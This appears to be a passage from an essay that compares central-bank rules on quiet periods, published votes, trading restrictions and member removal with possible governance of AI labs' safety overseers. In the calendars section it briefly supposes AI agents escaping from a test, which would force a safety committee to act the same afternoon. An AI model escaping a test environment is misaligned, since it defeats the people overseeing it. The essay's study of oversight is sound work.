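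A member who is recused from a decision because of a conflict of interest must also stop speaking publicly on that subject, unless the governor approves. Otherwise the member could still influence colleagues through the press. But if OpenAI adopted this rule and Zico Kolter recused himself from reviewing evidence Gray Swan supplied, he might have to stop explaining Gray Swan's tests in public.

The Bank publishes how each member voted, and each external member accounts for their votes in a separate report to the Treasury Committee, a group of MPs that scrutinises economic policy. In her *Annual Report to the Treasury Select Committee*, Greene (2026) explained that she began the year thinking further rate cuts would probably be appropriate, but then voted in the belief that persistent inflation was a bigger risk than weak demand.

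Members don't seem to lose their seats for dissenting. Zawya's *Bank of England's Dhingra reappointed to Monetary Policy Committee* described Dhingra as the committee's most consistent voter for looser policy. The government gave her a second term in the same month she voted for a rate cut twice as large as the majority wanted.

Publishing their votes doesn't seem to trap members in a position either. In November 2026 the committee voted 8–1 for a quarter-point rise, after voting 6–3 against one at the previous meeting (Popowicz, *Bank of England makes first rate hike since 2023*, 2026). The lone dissenter, Catherine Mann, wanted a half-point rise (Danske Bank, *Bank of England*, 2026), so all nine members supported higher rates shortly after six had opposed them. This is some reassurance about overseers with published positions. But an energy shock had given the members a respectable reason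 to change their minds, and they vote so often that no single reversal is very embarrassing. An overseer who has publicly warned of human extinction may find it harder to change position.

The Bank of England is less strict than the Fed about outside work. Its *Conflicts of interest and the Monetary Policy Committee* says that a job at a firm trading in currencies or interest-rate products is likely to disqualify a member, but that the Bank judges many other interests case by case. Members review their declarations every three months, and the Bank publishes a register. In the *Treasury Committee Re-appointment Questionnaire for Megan Greene* (2026), Greene, a committee member, disclosed a directorship at a Greek property company with no exposure to Britain.

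A harder case arose in 2015, when Gertjan Vlieghe joined from the hedge fund Brevan Howard and planned to stay in its long-term incentive plan. He agreed to be bought out after the chair of the Treasury Committee raised concerns, and the Bank promised to reconsider its code, as City AM's *Bank officials promise MPs they will revisit MPC code of conduct* reported. The present code also restricts new jobs for an agreed period after a member leaves, while the Bank keeps paying the equivalent of the member's fee.

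### Do quiet periods work?

Central Banking, a trade publication, found in 2021 that 16 of 32 central banks had a quiet period. These periods ranged from 2 to 21 days and averaged 10.

The usual justification for keeping officials quiet just before a decision is that markets overreact to anything they say then. *Purdah* (Ehrmann and Fratzscher, 2009), titled after an old name for this practice, tested this for the Fed by comparing market reactions to officials' statements shortly before meetings with reactions at other times. Short-term interest rates moved three to four times as much after statements made shortly before meetings, and markets became more volatile.

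Part of that difference may come from what the officials said. Someone who speaks when everyone expects silence may have something unusual to say, which might have moved markets at any time. Research on the European Central Bank (ECB) gives this explanation some support. In *The Not So Quiet Period*, Rieder and Gnan used confidential data to show that members of the ECB's governing council regularly broke the quiet period between 2008 and 2021, some much more than others. Breaches were linked to how far inflation in a member's own country was from the ECB's target, so they weren't random. Markets moved up to twice as much after a breach as after a typical speech between meetings, which is a smaller effect than at the Fed but in the same direction.

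Much market-moving speech also falls outside quiet periods. In *ECB communication and its impact on financial markets*, Istrefi, Odendahl and Sestieri tracked prices around 304 ECB meetings and 5,100 speeches, interviews and similar events between them. Market movements around the events between meetings were often as large as those after the ECB's policy announcements, or larger. To prevent all such movements, a central bank would have to stop its officials from speaking publicly all year.

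The Fed's second reason for its blackout is to help the committee deliberate. That reason would matter more to a lab's safety committee, whose members need to weigh the evidence on a model without defending what they recently said in an interview. None of the three studies tested this benefit, because they measured prices rather than the quality of decisions.

### Many voices

Critics say all this talking confuses people. If three officials give three different forecasts in a week, a business deciding whether to borrow may not know which to believe. Kitco's *Top tip central banks talk less smile more* (2023) suggested longer blackouts and, in uncertain times, a single agreed position for media appearances, though it admitted that this might suppress some dissent.

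Kevin Warsh, who became Fed chair in May 2026, has gone some way in this direction. He sharply shortened the committee's post-meeting statement and removed its guidance about the next rate move, because he thinks markets have come to depend on that guidance too much. *Warsh's gamble* (Rugaber, 2026) quoted an analyst who thought mortgage rates might end up a quarter of a point higher as a result. But Warsh has less control over his colleagues' speeches than over his own. *Warsh's push to pare back Fed communications has real limits* (Campbell, 2026) found that officials other than the chair have spoken increasingly often over the past few decades, so if Warsh says less, the public may simply listen to them instead.

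Several former officials think the Fed now says too little. Its rate-setting committee will soon vote less often, and William English, who once ran the Fed's monetary affairs division, argued that "the longer the gap, the more communication does matter". Donald Kohn, a former vice chair, said that markets can't adjust in advance to worries the Fed never voices, according to Raw Story's *Silence by Trump’s Fed chief risks rattling markets* (2026). In 1994, for example, the Fed surprised investors by raising rates for the first time in five years, and the Dow Jones index of American shares fell 2.4% that day.

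There is also some evidence that public disagreement among central bankers does less harm than critics fear. In a 2007 comparison of three central banks, Ehrmann and Fratzscher found that Fed officials expressed quite different views in public, while ECB officials mostly kept to a common line. Investors predicted the two banks' decisions about equally well. The banks differ in many other ways, so this can't prove that disagreement is harmless, but it is evidence against the idea that a committee's members must agree in public for people to understand it.

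Visible disagreement can also help people judge how firm a decision is. The Bank of England's 3–6 vote showed that a third of the committee already wanted higher rates, and anyone could read why. Announcing only that rates would stay the same would have hidden this. Individual members' views are most useful to people who want to predict the next decision, such as bond traders. A split among the experts who examined an AI model is important evidence for anyone judging whether the model is dangerous.

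### The 2021 trading scandal

The Fed gives its officials wide freedom to speak but strictly limits what they may own, and most of those limits follow from a scandal. In 2021, financial disclosures showed that Dallas Fed president Robert Kaplan and Boston Fed president Eric Rosengren had traded actively in 2020, while the Fed was supporting markets through the pandemic. Rosengren had traded in property investment trusts while publicly warning about commercial property. Both men left, and that October the Fed announced that senior officials could no longer buy individual shares or bonds (Lanman, 2021, *Federal Reserve bans officials from buying stocks and bonds*). *Fed Overhaul Investment and Trading Rules Following Resignations of Top Officials* (Siegel, 2022) reported that a third policymaker had resigned by the time the Fed's policy committee adopted detailed rules in February 2022.

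Rosengren's case shows why central bankers need separate rules for what they say and what they invest in. His warnings about property may have been sound and useful, but once people knew about his trades, they could wonder whether one had influenced the other. The Fed restricted its officials' investments rather than telling them to say less about markets.

The rules also cover spouses and minor children. Senior officials may not buy individual shares or funds that concentrate on one industry. They may not own individual bonds, cryptocurrencies, commodities or foreign currencies as investments, or trade in derivatives. An official who is free to say in public where interest rates should go therefore may not own a ten-year US Treasury note. The rules let officials keep shares they already own, though other ethics rules may require a sale.

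To trade the investments they are still allowed, such as a broad mutual fund, officials generally have to give 45 days' notice, which they can't withdraw, and name a window of no more than seven days for the trade. The committee usually meets about every 45 days, so an official normally has to commit to a trade before knowing what the committee will decide next. Officials must usually hold what they buy for a year. They can't trade during a blackout, or in a period of market stress unless they had clearance beforehand.

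*The Board Can Further Enhance the Design and Effectiveness* (2023), a report by the Federal Reserve's Office of Inspector General (OIG), found that the first version of the rules left out some people with access to the committee's most confidential information. In 2024 the committee extended its strictest limits to more staff and began requiring some of them to submit transaction statements so it could check their disclosures (ICBA, *Fed strengthens investing standards on senior officials*, 2024). The current policy also says that employees with confidential information should not bet on the committee's decisions, including on prediction markets. An AI overseer who knew when a lab planned to release a model could similarly make money by betting on the release date.

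### Calendars, secrets and job security

Quiet periods depend on a calendar that everyone knows, so an official reveals nothing by going quiet. According to the *Transcript of Chairman Warsh's Press Conference Opening Statement* (2026), the FOMC will still meet eight times in 2027 and will set rates at seven of those meetings. Warsh expects six rate-setting meetings in 2028.

An AI lab releases a model when it is ready, or when competition forces it to, and usually keeps the date secret. If Christiano cancelled his interviews ten days before each release, rivals and investors would soon learn to watch for the cancellations. Some safety decisions, such as whether staff may use a new model internally, have no release date. Others can't wait ten days, since the committee may have to act the same afternoon when agents escape from a test.

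The Fed's rule against discussing meetings would also be more restrictive at a lab. Fed officials can refer to published minutes, and outsiders can check much of their reasoning against public statistics on prices and jobs. OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee keeps its proceedings confidential, and much of its evidence concerns trade secrets. Members limited to the published record could explain almost nothing about how they reached a decision.

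Central banks have no competitors in the ordinary sense either, so no customer leaves for another central bank when Dhingra says that British interest rates are too high. An AI lab might well lose customers and investors if one of its directors says that its security is bad, which gives it a commercial reason to want that director gone. The Bank of England can't remove an external member simply for embarrassing it. Its governing body must find that the member is unable or unfit to do the job, or has interests that substantially affect that work, and the Chancellor must consent. Toner's fellow directors could have removed her by majority vote.
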